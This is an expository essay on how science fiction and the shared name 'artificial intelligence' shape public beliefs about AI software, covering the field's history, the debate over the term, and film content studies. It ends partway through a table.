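# How fiction shapes what people think artificial intelligence is

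## Machines in stories and the research field that shares their name

Artificial intelligence, or AI, is the name of a research field within computer science. It is also the usual name for software that companies have built on the field's results, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, and for thinking machines in fiction. The best known of these machines is probably HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns against its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Many people encountered such characters long before they used the software. Some writers therefore argue that people apply what they learned from the films to the products because both have the same name.

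The shared-name argument combines three claims: stories change what people believe about real technology, they do so because fictional machines and real technology share a name, and the resulting beliefs are false. The first claim could be true without the other two, since a film could change people's opinions whatever anyone calls its machine, and could even make those opinions more accurate. Here, "fictional AI" means any thinking machine in a story, whatever the story calls it, and "AI system" means real software that people sell or study as AI.

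### Thinking machines before 1955

Stories about artificial beings are far older than the research field of artificial intelligence. Beall, in *Artificial Intelligence*, starts with Talos, an eight-foot bronze warrior mentioned by the Greek poet Hesiod around 700 BC. Zeus set Talos to guard Crete, where it patrolled the coast, threw boulders at enemy ships, and could turn red hot and kill people by embracing them. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, point to Sumerian, Chinese, Jewish, Christian and Muslim stories in which someone makes life out of dead matter.

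The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Its robots are synthetic humans that a company makes for drudgery, and according to a summary relayed by Pam (2021), they eventually rebel and destroy humanity. The linguist Emily Bender notes in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Čapek's robots were biological. She also lists Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), which introduced his Three Laws of Robotics, and Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), in which a computer becomes sentient.

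The phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in fiction before it became the name of a research field. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* cites Edmond Hamilton's "Moon of the Unforgotten", published in the magazine *Startling Stories* in January 1951, in which the robot Grag has "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". Hamilton uses the phrase for something Grag has, as a person might have a good memory, rather than for Grag itself. *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2022), by the word researcher Garson O'Toole, credits McCarthy with naming the field and Hamilton with the earliest known use for a fictional robot. Nothing suggests that the field's scientists had read the story.

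Real computers, meanwhile, already had a reputation as minds. *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think* (1949), the first popular book on computer technology. Berkeley defined a mechanical brain loosely, as anything that handled information, moved it from one part of the machine to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. He told readers how to build one at home out of relays and two light bulbs. In 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann had described the parts of his planned computer as "neurons", "organs" and "memory", though only "memory" caught on. The name AI can't have started the habit of talking about computers as if they were brains, because the habit is older than the name.

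### The Dartmouth proposal

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, spent the summer of 1955 at IBM with Nathaniel Rochester's research group. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of McCarthy (2024), he and Rochester persuaded Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky to join them in proposing a summer workshop. Shannon, who was at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded the statistical theory of information. Minsky was at Harvard and had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. McCarthy led the writing of the proposal, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the workshop.

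McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for two months and ten men in the summer of 1956. The project rested on a conjecture: that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, learning included, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal offers no proof of this and no definition of intelligence. It goes straight on to seven topics:

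- programs that make full use of existing computers
- the use of language by a computer
- networks of artificial neurons
- a theory of how much calculation a problem needs
- self-improvement by machines
- the forming of abstractions
- the role of randomness in creativity

Some of the topics in the 1955 "Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" are ordinary computer science, such as the fourth, which asks how to measure the efficiency of a calculation. The fifth overlaps with fiction. The proposal states that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, which is also a premise of many stories about machines that escape control.

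The proposal never explains its choice of name. McCarthy explained it about three decades later, in a critical review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book by sociologists and philosophers (McCarthy 1988). One of his reasons was to get away from "cybernetics", the study of control and feedback in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had made famous. McCarthy thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He added that the group was interested in human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks.

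Later writers also see salesmanship in the phrase. Bender says it was a marketing term from its first use, grouping unrelated problems under a name that would appeal to a funder. LaCroix and colleagues call it a provocative label for attracting attention and money. This reading is plausible, since the document was a grant application that covered a mix of topics. But the only reason McCarthy himself named was the quarrel with cybernetics, though he said there were others. None of these accounts attributes the choice even partly to science fiction.

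### "Complex information processing"

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth having already designed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic by searching through possible steps and dropping the unpromising ones. They disliked the name "artificial intelligence" and preferred to call the field "complex information processing" (IEEE Computer Society, *Herbert A. Simon*).

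A 1956 text by the two men, which Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reprints in part, applies their term to learning, problem solving and pattern recognition. It says such a process is complex because it consists of a very large number of subprocesses of very different kinds, none of them central. Each may be simple, but they operate in a complex pattern, and many only determine when others will run. Their term therefore describes how a program is put together, whereas "artificial intelligence" describes what its builders hope it will be.

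The same page quotes Cosma Shalizi, who thinks there would be many fewer myths to contend with if the duller name had won. He may be right, but nobody can test the claim, and Simon's own language gives some reason to doubt it. Six months before Dartmouth, Simon told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas, so a bland official name did not keep him from using the language of the stories.

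Simon's stated objection, in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), was to "artificial" rather than "intelligence". His dictionary listed "sham" and "spurious" among the synonyms for "artificial". His group's other candidate, "simulation of cognitive processes", had a similar problem, because the dictionary defined "simulate" as counterfeiting or pretending. He concluded that "artificial intelligence" was here to stay and that it would be easier to cleanse the phrase than to get rid of it. He expected it to become so idiomatic in time that nobody would bother to make facile points about it.

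### When film machines became "AIs"

The new term soon spread beyond universities. A word history, *artificial intelligence / AI* (2025), found it in a Michigan newspaper in April 1958, in a forecast that by 2000 "artificial intelligence machines" would write letters, translate languages, clean houses and drive cars. The abbreviation "A.I." was in use by 1963, when Minsky put it on a memo at MIT.

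Novelists then borrowed the term "artificial intelligence" from researchers and put an article in front of it, which the Dartmouth group had not done. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's earliest example of "an artificial intelligence" as a thing is from Frank Herbert's *Dune Messiah*, in August 1969, though the editors are still looking for an older one. In 1973 Gardner Dozois wrote of "the Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and made it the work of MIT and Bell Labs, the real institutions where Minsky and Shannon had worked.

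Film was slower to adopt the field's name. In *2001*, a television interviewer introduces HAL as both the latest result in "machine intelligence" and a computer, according to Filmsite's transcription of the dialogue. "Machine intelligence" was close to a synonym for AI among researchers; a group that included McCarthy used the two terms interchangeably in 1972. But the astronauts and HAL itself say "computer" when they discuss HAL. *WarGames* (1983) brings the research field into its plot through Stephen Falken, an early artificial-intelligence researcher who invented the film's military machine. The machine itself is a computer known by an acronym, WOPR, and it nearly starts a nuclear war because it mistakes the war for a game.

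By the 1990s journalists routinely called HAL an artificial intelligence. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1997, five years later than in the film, and the press marked the novel's date. In *Wired* magazine, Garfinkel (1997) called HAL "an artificial intelligence" that could think, talk, see, feel and occasionally go berserk. The Los Angeles Times' *2001 Is Near, but 'Hal' Is Not* (1997) judged the research field against the film, under a headline stating that artificial intelligence had not fulfilled the promise of the science-fiction classic. Not everyone adopted the term, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *2001* describes HAL as a "neurotic Computer".

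Steven Spielberg used the term as the title of his 2001 film about a robot boy, *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Since then, people have come to apply it to almost all earlier fictional machines as well. In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison could give three examples of "the AI from science fiction" without explaining what they had in common: Jarvis, the disembodied butler of the *Iron Man* films; Data, the android officer of *Star Trek*; and the T-800, the killer robot of *The Terminator* (1984).

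These examples are scattered and nobody has counted them systematically, so the dates are rough. They still weaken a simple version of the shared-name argument. In 1968, audiences of *2001: A Space Odyssey* watched HAL, which the film called a computer, the same word they used for the real machines at banks and universities. If HAL changed what they thought of those machines, the change hardly required the word "AI".

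### What goes by the name in 2026

Until recently, companies were reluctant to use the term "artificial intelligence". Willison recalls that five to ten years before he wrote, people who built these products tended to say "machine learning" or "deep learning", and that this changed with programs that felt a little closer to the AI of science fiction.

In late 2026, most people encounter a few kinds of products called artificial intelligence. Chatbots answer questions and write text in conversation. Agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a program or booking a trip, by operating other software. Image generators turn written descriptions into pictures. Recommendation systems choose which video, song or product a person sees next, usually without conversation. Bender's longer list also includes programs that predict the shape of proteins, transcribe speech or match photographs of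 the same face. She objects that these are separate, purpose-built systems and that the shared label makes them look like one flexible thing. She is right about face matchers and music recommenders, but the objection fits chatbots less well, because a single model behind a chatbot can translate, summarise, write code and explain a chess opening.

That model is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Its developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. An automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and shifts the adjustable numbers slightly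 to make that token more probable. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can write by picking a likely token, adding it to the text, and repeating the calculation on the longer text. Further training, in which people or other programs score whole answers, turns the model into a chatbot that follows instructions. Many current models also produce a long intermediate text, which their makers call reasoning, before they give an answer. To make an agent, developers let the model write commands as well as prose, run the commands, and feed the results back in as text. LaCroix and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether any of this captures meaning. Predicting one token at a time puts no obvious limit on what the model can produce, since a mathematical proof is also a string of tokens.

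"AI" can thus mean a faculty that Hamilton's robot possesses, a research field, a character or a product. Linguists call this polysemy, where one word has several related meanings. LaCroix and colleagues contrast it with homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a form, as with a ball that people kick and a ball where they dance. The two senses of "ball" are too different for people to draw conclusions about one from the other. The senses of "AI" are close enough to make such conclusions tempting, but surveys and experiments would have to show whether people draw them.

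The term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists partly to keep these senses apart. It usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though its definition is disputed. Willison proposed it as the proper name for what people know from films, which would leave "AI" free for the products, although he calls the term vague and infuriatingly hard to pin down. But the ambition behind AGI has always been part of the field. McCarthy (1978) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a short definition he kept on file at Stanford, that researchers ultimately hoped to make programs with general intelligence at or above the human level. A filmgoer who thinks AI researchers are trying to build a harmless version of HAL therefore understands the goal McCarthy described.

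## The argument that one name carries ideas from films to software

Written out in full, the shared-name argument is a chain of four causal claims:

1. People file fictional AI and AI systems under one concept because the two share a name.
2. Stories supply much of what that concept contains.
3. People apply this content to software.
4. The beliefs they form in this way change how far they trust the software, how they use it and which policies they support.

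Suppose a patient reads that her hospital uses AI to sort X-rays. She knows the word from films in which AIs have secret plans, so she wonders whether the X-ray program has them too and insists on a human radiologist. All four claims are true of her. The argument implies that she would have let the program sort her X-ray if the hospital had called it "image-scoring software". Her belief is false, because an X-ray sorter takes in an image and puts out a number, but the argument doesn't require it to be false.

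Writers who argue this way usually state one or two of the claims and assume the rest. Others think stories matter but give the name no role. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), for example, quotes the philosopher Stephen Cave and colleagues as saying that stories about intelligent machines matter because they form the backdrop to real AI systems.

### One concept or two

The name matters only if people think of HAL and ChatGPT as the same kind of thing because both are called "AI". A psychologist could test this by telling people a story about a machine that can't lie, calling it "an AI" for half of them and "a computer" for the rest, and then asking whether a real chatbot can lie. The claim holds if people apply the new fact to the chatbot mainly when the names match, and fails if they do so equally under both names or not at all.

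The game scholar Ian Bogost (2017), in *‘Artificial Intelligence’ Has Become Meaningless*, took his definition of AI from science fiction, where a machine counts as AI if it is sentient or, failing that, has enough awareness of itself to show skill, make its own choices and surprise people. When he asked the AI researcher Charles Isbell what the term should mean, Isbell's first answer was "Making computers act like they do in the movies." Bogost found that products called AI in 2017 fell short of the fictional standard: typos could fool Google's system for spotting toxic comments, a "Tennis Club AI" was a better line sensor, and Facebook's system for detecting suicidal thoughts was a pattern-matching filter that flagged posts for human staff.

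Bogost is often cited in support of the shared-name argument, but his essay doesn't fit it well. He compares the tennis sensor with the machines in films and concludes that the sensor is "just software". A reader who made the same comparison would expect less of the sensor, whereas according to the shared-name argument, people expect more. Psychologists call the first reaction contrast and the second assimilation, and a shared concept can produce either. At the end, Bogost partly defends the science-fiction standard, because a high standard can remind people that current systems are nothing special. He was writing when he could still describe chatbots as mostly glorified phone trees. He criticizes companies and journalists for lowering the standard and so making ordinary software look more impressive than it is.

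In *The "Artificial Intelligence" Name is Doing Just Fine, Thank You*, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies (2017) replied that a list of poor AI systems doesn't make the term meaningless, just as bad paintings don't make the word "painting" meaningless. He argued that most words lack strict definitions and work by what Wittgenstein called family resemblance. Games, for example, have overlapping similarities but no single feature that they all share. Davies did find "AI" ambiguous in one way, because people use it both for a field's techniques and for a single agent that can do every kind of thinking a human can. Films may have made this confusion worse, but it could have arisen without them, since McCarthy's own definition of the field included the ambition to build such an agent.

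Words with several related meanings usually cause little trouble, because context shows which one the speaker means. People who hear that a laptop has a virus don't think it has a fever, but they do conclude, correctly, that the virus can spread to other laptops. A shared word can therefore carry some ideas from one meaning to another, but not all of them.

Willison used to write "LLMs" or "Generative AI" in his headlines because he worried that "Artificial Intelligence" would give readers a false mental model of "a sci-fi system like Data from Star Trek". In January 2024 he announced that he would stop avoiding the term, rely on context, and trust readers not to think of Skynet, the computer system that takes control in the *Terminator* films. He changed his mind because most people didn't know what a large language model was, so he had to explain the term every time.

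Willison partly retracted the post two days later. In *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he still planned to use the word, but he accepted that there were many good arguments against it and apologised for having called them unhelpful. He described keeping it as a personal decision and said his big error had been to imply that others should do the same. He believed throughout that people bring ideas from science fiction to chatbots, but he stopped believing that a different word would help much. He therefore accepts most of the argument but doubts that the name has much effect, though he has no data on what his readers pictured under either term.

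Willison (2024) wrote on the social network Mastodon that researchers had used their term consistently for decades, and that it wasn't their fault if science fiction "redefined it from under them". A user called lgw4 objected that machines with human-like intelligence had been in fiction since the 19th century, and bet that McCarthy knew it. Willison replied that he knew about *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel of 1872, but had understood that McCarthy was the first to use the term. Willison was talking about the phrase, but lgw4 is plainly right that the idea is older. This counts against the shared-name argument, since people evidently linked machines to minds without needing the phrase.

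### What the stories supply

The media scholar Jonas Kaiser comes closest to making the whole argument in *“AI” discourse as misinformation*. He argues that most people's idea of AI comes more from decades of fiction than from reality. He contrasts "AI" with "blockchain", a word that nobody used before the technology existed and that therefore had no fictional characters attached to it. When a news story says only "AI", he thinks, readers imagine a machine closer to AGI than to generative AI, which is software that produces text or images. He charted US coverage from November 2020 to November 2023 and found that journalists typically write plain "AI". He calls this misinformation when the story is about a program such as ChatGPT.

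Kaiser's chart counts words in articles, so it can't show what readers took the words to mean. He also notes that only 18% of Americans had used a program like ChatGPT while more than half were concerned about AI, and finds the gap unsurprising given the fiction. But people often worry about technologies they have no direct experience with, such as nuclear power. News reports about job losses could produce the same gap among people who never watch science fiction.

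Better evidence would come from comparing people who know the stories with otherwise similar people who don't, and looking for beliefs that match particular stories. If both groups describe AI in the same way, or if their descriptions follow the news, advertising or their own use of the products, then stories contribute little to what people think AI is. Jim Gardner, a commenter whom Willison quotes, suggests the influence of products when he says that "AI" means something different to researchers than to laypeople "who only know of ChatGPT". Kaiser instead describes a public that has learned about AI from films. Both descriptions could be accurate for different people, or for the same people a few years apart.

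A House of Lords committee agreed with Kaiser in 2018, several years before ChatGPT. It excused non-specialists for picturing AI as a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions", or as a highly intelligent, disembodied voice that helped with all sorts of tasks. It attributed both pictures to popular culture and the media. The committee was guessing what the public pictured, and the helpful voice it described now sounds much like an ordinary product.

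Isabella Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, quotes the committee and agrees that film machines give a distorted image of the technology when people take them literally, which she thinks they shouldn't. She argues that storytellers start with a drama that needs an enemy, a victim or a hero, rather than with AI. They use a machine because they can adjust it to fit the role. This is why film robots want to be human and film computers want to rule, and why human actors so often play them.

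The machines in these stories stand for something other than AI. Hermann reads Data's story as being about what it means to be accepted as an equal, and the robots of *I, Robot* (2004) as a reflection of human enslavement. She borrows a reading of HAL as an organisation that can't admit its flaws and blames human error. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) treats Skynet as an image of totalitarian government. She also notes that the 2020 television version of *Brave New World* replaced the novel's human rulers with an AI called Indra, which suggests that "an AI" has become a convenient way to depict any unaccountable power.

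These readings come from Hermann and other critics, not from interviews with audiences. If audiences did watch films this way, they would leave the cinema thinking about bureaucracy, and their concept of AI would hardly change. But Hermann writes that the full meaning is available to "native speakers" of the genre, people who know its conventions, and most people who buy tickets to a blockbuster don't. A viewer can also take in both levels, because someone who sees HAL as a stubborn institution has still watched a computer refuse to open a door.

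Her sharpest criticism is of people who use film conventions to inform. The Guardian presented a short film, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2017), as raising important questions about the ethics of AI. In it, a human actor plays a robot that becomes superintelligent and escapes human control. Given how the Guardian presented the film, a viewer could reasonably take this literally.

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, also attacks literal readings, and she traces some of the ideas back to AI researchers. She writes that Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001*, was "seduced by a narrative spun by AI scientists". If she is right, part of what audiences learned from HAL was the field's own forecast, which the film repeated rather than invented.

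### From the general idea to a particular program

Someone can believe that AI may one day take over the world and still treat the chatbot on their phone as a gadget. A survey that finds film-like opinions about "AI" therefore doesn't show that people apply them to software. To show that, it would need to find film-like beliefs about particular products, such as the belief that a spam filter could develop feelings.

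Bender writes that when scientists and technologists talk earnestly of artificial intelligence, they "leverage their audiences' familiarity with the speculative worlds of science fiction". She also holds that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. If so, an idea from a film can survive because people have no single kind of thing to check it against, whereas someone with odd ideas about dishwashers can correct them by looking at one.

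Bender offers no evidence that audiences make this connection, and after her introduction she explains AI's appeal mostly in other ways. One of these explanations does involve the name. Chatbots impress people because they produce fluent language, and she argues that the label "AI" lets salespeople use that impression to sell systems that have nothing to do with language, such as one that sorts X-rays. In that case the name carries ideas from ChatGPT to other software, rather than from films.

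A story in *Terminator won't save us* (2018), a post by Hermann for the German research institute HIIG, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the name "AI". Aya Jaff, an entrepreneur who worked with machine learning, said that when she talked about her job, people at first thought she built Hollywood-like robots that might take over the world. Her listeners were clearly applying ideas from films to real work, but Hermann doesn't record which words she used. If she told them "machine learning", the name "AI" can't have caused the confusion. Hermann also complains that editors illustrate articles about AI with pictures of the Terminator. A reader who sees that picture next to a story about hospital software can connect the two without the name.

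The last claim in the chain is about conduct. Jerry Kaplan's *AI's PR Problem* (2017) opens with the robot uprising in the television series *Westworld* and moves on to real worries. A European Parliament committee wanted intelligent robots registered, and a campaign opposed autonomous weapons. "One problem is the name itself," Kaplan suggests, and people would probably worry less if the field had a less spooky one. A pollster could test this by describing the same registration rule to one group as a rule for AI and to another as a rule for automated machines. Equal support would count against Kaplan. The name probably doesn't account for much of the opposition to autonomous weapons, since a missile that chooses its own targets would alarm people whatever it was called.

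Kaiser gives an example of too much trust, a lawyer who filed a brief written with ChatGPT, and finds it unsurprising given what people imagine AI to be. But the lawyer can't have learned to rely on a machine from *The Terminator*. If a film was responsible, *Star Trek* is a better candidate, because its ship's computer answers questions correctly. If a frightening film can explain distrust and a reassuring one can explain trust, the argument fits whatever people do, which is a serious weakness. Its supporters need to state in advance which stories should produce which beliefs.

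LaCroix and colleagues cite a result that makes it less likely that films mainly teach people to fear AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel found in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. People with little knowledge should depend most on films, so if films mainly taught fear, these people should have been the least receptive. The result is consistent with films mainly making AI seem wonderful, or with films having little effect on how receptive people are.

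### Misleading words with no film behind them

Two well-known criticisms of AI's vocabulary often appear alongside the shared-name argument, though neither is mainly about fiction. The older one is *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is the name a programmer gives to a piece of code as a reminder of its purpose, and it does not affect how the code runs. But a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

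The researcher Melanie Mitchell later took up the phrase in "Why AI is Harder Than We Think", as one of several fallacies in how people think about AI, according to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that she recommends plainer language. For instance, one might say that a system's output contains an answer instead of saying that the system knows it.

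In McDermott's example, the ordinary English meaning of "understand", not a film, misleads an expert who wrote the code himself. Likewise, if the name AI inflates people's expectations, the cause could be the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" rather than films, since the word meant cleverness long before there were films about robots. McDermott's advice is still useful for testing the shared-name argument, because removing the suggestive name would show which beliefs remain without it.

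LaCroix and colleagues made the newer criticism in 2026. They call polysemy innocent when it is just the normal flexibility of language. It becomes strategic when a speaker communicates one sense to some listeners and another to others, or suggests both to the same listener while remaining able to deny one. Puns are a harmless example of strategic polysemy. They call the harmful kind in AI "glosslighting", which means using a technical term so that it evokes its familiar meaning, then retreating to the technical one when somebody objects.

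"Agent" is one of their examples. In everyday use, an agent has goals, deliberates and may be to blame for what it does. In a product, they write, an agent is a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A company can use the everyday sense in its advertising and the technical sense to defend itself. They make a similar complaint about Wei and colleagues, who left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'" but put "Elicits Reasoning" in the title of their well-known paper on getting models to write out intermediate steps. They also include "language model", because it suggests to outsiders that the program captures meaning.

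Innocent and strategic polysemy are hard to tell apart in practice. LaCroix and colleagues first define strategic polysemy by what a speaker intends, then extend it to speakers who intend no deception, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward the ambiguous term. Under the wider definition, hardly any popular term in AI would count as innocent. Glyph Lefkowitz, a programmer whom Willison quotes, makes a clearer distinction. He says some marketers and executives use "AI" because laypeople misunderstand it, with investors vaguely picturing a machine god and expecting profits, and users expecting it to solve their problems. Many others, he says, use it because their whole industry does, and they would gain little by holding out for "machine learning".

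The paper has a good answer to the claim that context separates meanings. It argues that until the 1990s such words circulated mostly among specialists who knew the words' limits. A 1982 report on automatic summarising used "hallucinations" for complete misreadings that a program gave without any warning, and a specialist reading it was unlikely to imagine a computer seeing things. Newspaper readers now meet the same word without that background, so context doesn't separate the meanings for them.

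Fiction comes up in about one sentence of the argument. LaCroix and colleagues write that machines that threaten humanity are a common trope in science fiction, and that this makes popular audiences particularly susceptible to speculation about superintelligence. They cite Hermann for this, but Hermann's article interprets films and doesn't test how susceptible audiences are. Their main examples don't depend on films, since someone who had never seen one could still think that a "hallucinating" program perceives things.

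### A machine that talks

The main rival explanation is that the software resembles the AI in films. HAL and ChatGPT both talk, so a person who has just had a conversation with a computer may think of HAL whatever the software is called. In Willison's words, language models "really do look like the AI from science fiction" at first glance. They hold conversations and can say something about almost any subject, so it is easy to equate them with Jarvis or Data. In early 2024 he thought people lost this illusion as they used the models more and noticed the flaws. If he was right, film-like beliefs should be strongest in new users and fade with practice, even if the name never changes.

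People can react strongly to a machine that talks, even a very simple one. Joseph Weizenbaum published his chatbot ELIZA in 1966, two years before HAL appeared on screen. Bender explains that it followed a short list of rules. It turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", and the word "everybody" could trigger "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, from whom such questions seem natural. Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and professional psychologists were excited about using it to make therapy more widely available.

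In Bender's explanation, people make sense of a sentence by working out what its author must have been trying to convey, which means imagining an author with knowledge and intentions. They do this by reflex, even when the author is a program, so the explanation doesn't depend on the name or the films. ELIZA isn't a perfect test of this, because it had a woman's name and its therapist version was called DOCTOR, and both may have encouraged people to treat it as a person. But people didn't need to know HAL or to have heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" to confide in ELIZA.

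The explanations predict different results for an experiment in which three groups of people use the same chatbot for ten minutes. The only difference is the label at the top of the screen, which is "AI" for one group, "language model" for another and "statistical model" for the third. Everyone is then asked whether the program has aims of its own, whether it could be deceiving them and whether they would let it choose a medicine. If the name carries ideas from films, people who saw "AI" should give more film-like answers than people who saw "statistical model". If the chatbot's resemblance to machines in films is responsible, the groups should give similar answers, because they all used the same program. Including the X-ray sorter, which never talks, would make the difference clearer.

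| What the experimenter changes | If the name carries the ideas | If resemblance does |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's label, from "statistical model" to "AI" | More film-like beliefs | No change |
| The X-ray sorter's label, from "statistical model" to "AI" | More film-like beliefs | No change |
| The program, from X-ray sorter to chatbot, with "statistical model" on both | No change | More film-like beliefs |

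Both explanations could be partly right, in which case beliefs would shift in all three rows. Conversation might also be so vivid that nobody pays attention to the label, so an effect of the name should be easier to detect with the X-ray sorter. The group that saw "language model" is the hardest to interpret. The term comes from engineering and has no history in films, so if the shared-name argument is right, this group should answer much like the people who saw "statistical model". But many people have now read that ChatGPT is a language model, so "AI" and "language model" may make them think of the same product.

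Even a clear effect of the label wouldn't show that films caused it. The psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues have run experiments that change only a system's name, and any such result could reflect the plain meaning of "intelligence" or the dullness of "statistical". To test whether films play a part, an experimenter would also have to ask what people have watched. If the name affects people by reminding them of stories, it should make a large difference to those who know HAL and the Terminator well, and very little to those who have never heard of either.

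## What the stories show, and how real systems compare

Researchers study how stories portray AI through content analysis, in which they choose a set of films or books, ask the same questions about each one and count the answers. Typical questions are whether the machine has a body, how well it talks and whether it harms anyone. The studies consistently find that fictional machines tend to have bodies and talk like people, but their results differ on whether the machines are mostly dangerous.

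### Robots on screen

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) is a summary of four workshops rather than a content analysis. The society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held the workshops in Cambridge and London, where more than 150 experts discussed stories about AI in the English-speaking West. The experts saw a strong tendency to give intelligent machines human form, and the report suggests three reasons. People regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings as human-shaped. The machines often do human jobs, as the translator C-3PO does in *Star Wars*. And films need bodies on screen, which human actors provide. There are exceptions, such as the Minds that govern a whole society in Iain M. Banks's novels.

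Counts of films support this. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) found 108 different robots in 134 films. Of these, 74 were humanoid, and 63 of the 74 had metal parts, although most real social robots are plastic. The researchers judged that 68 of the 74 could interact with people at almost a human level. Almost half of all the robots were servants or soldiers, and another 15% started as servants but left their duties during the story. The list counts Samantha, the bodiless operating system in *Her* (2013), as a robot. Saffari and colleagues call their films the "best", but a film needed only a score above 5 on the film site IMDb to be included. About a third of the films came from the five years before the study, and fewer than 6% from before 1980.

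Chris Noessel, who was working on a medical AI system at IBM, made a count covering a longer period for his blog about interfaces in science fiction. In *Untold AI* (2018), he compiled a list of films and series, starting with *Metropolis* (1927), from a workshop's suggestions, a Wikipedia list and IMDb keywords. The list later grew to 120 titles. In one post he gave the share of titles with a robot as about 84%, and in a later one as about 74%. Only the lower figure fits his other numbers, 42% for titles with a disembodied AI and 16% for titles with both.

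### Servants, villains and control

Noessel also rated how each title seems meant to make its audience feel about AI, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). *The Terminator* got −2, and *Star Trek: The Next Generation* got 2 because of Data. The average started very low, because *Metropolis* has an evil robot, and rose over the decades to slightly below zero.

Noessel's second measure was the message of each story. For each title, he wrote down what it implied people should do about AI now, reusing the same wording when another title implied the same thing. *Untold AI* lists 35 of these messages. The most common is that AI will be a useful servant, followed by the message that evil people will use AI for evil ends. The message that AI will want to subjugate humanity ranks third, and the message that it will want to eliminate humanity ranks only fourteenth. Noessel did all the coding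 himself and calls it more of a craft than a science. He also concedes that someone who wrote a story about one tyrannical computer might deny having said anything about other AIs.

A smaller study found a similar mixture. Oliveira and Yadollahi (2023) analysed 34 popular films and franchises and found that the robots were either extremely sociable or violent and destructive, with the sociable kind slightly more common. Relations between people and robots were therefore mostly friendly or antagonistic.

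Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked for recurring hopes and fears instead of friendly and hostile characters. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works and arranged what they found in four pairs:

| The hope | The fear that goes with it |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil every desire | People no longer needing each other |
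| Power over others | Machines turning against their owners |

Cave and Dihal think control decides whether people see the hope or the fear in each pair. A general may hope for a robot army to command, for example, but fear it once it stops obeying. Gabriel Recchia similarly searched a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. But the 300 works Cave and Dihal studied include non-fiction as well as fiction, so the pairs describe how people have imagined AI in general and can't show how much of this comes from novels and films.

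These results count against the idea that stories teach a single lesson. A child who has watched *Star Wars* and *The Terminator* has seen both a loyal translator and a relentless killer, and the films' content doesn't predict which one the child will think of when a chatbot answers a question.

### Four kinds of machine

The most careful coding of fictional AIs comes from Japan. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with seven experts from the country's association of science fiction and fantasy writers to choose 115 examples, dating from 1912 to 2019. They couldn't find the works by searching for "AI", because the early ones don't use the term. Of the 115 AIs, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films.

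Two raters scored traits such as friendliness, language ability and resemblance to a human body on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. Their agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a statistical procedure that merges the most similar machines into larger and larger groups, and stopped it when four groups remained. The table gives the average score of each group.

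| Type | Number | Example | Friendliness | Consciousness | Language | Human shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 18 | The robot mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
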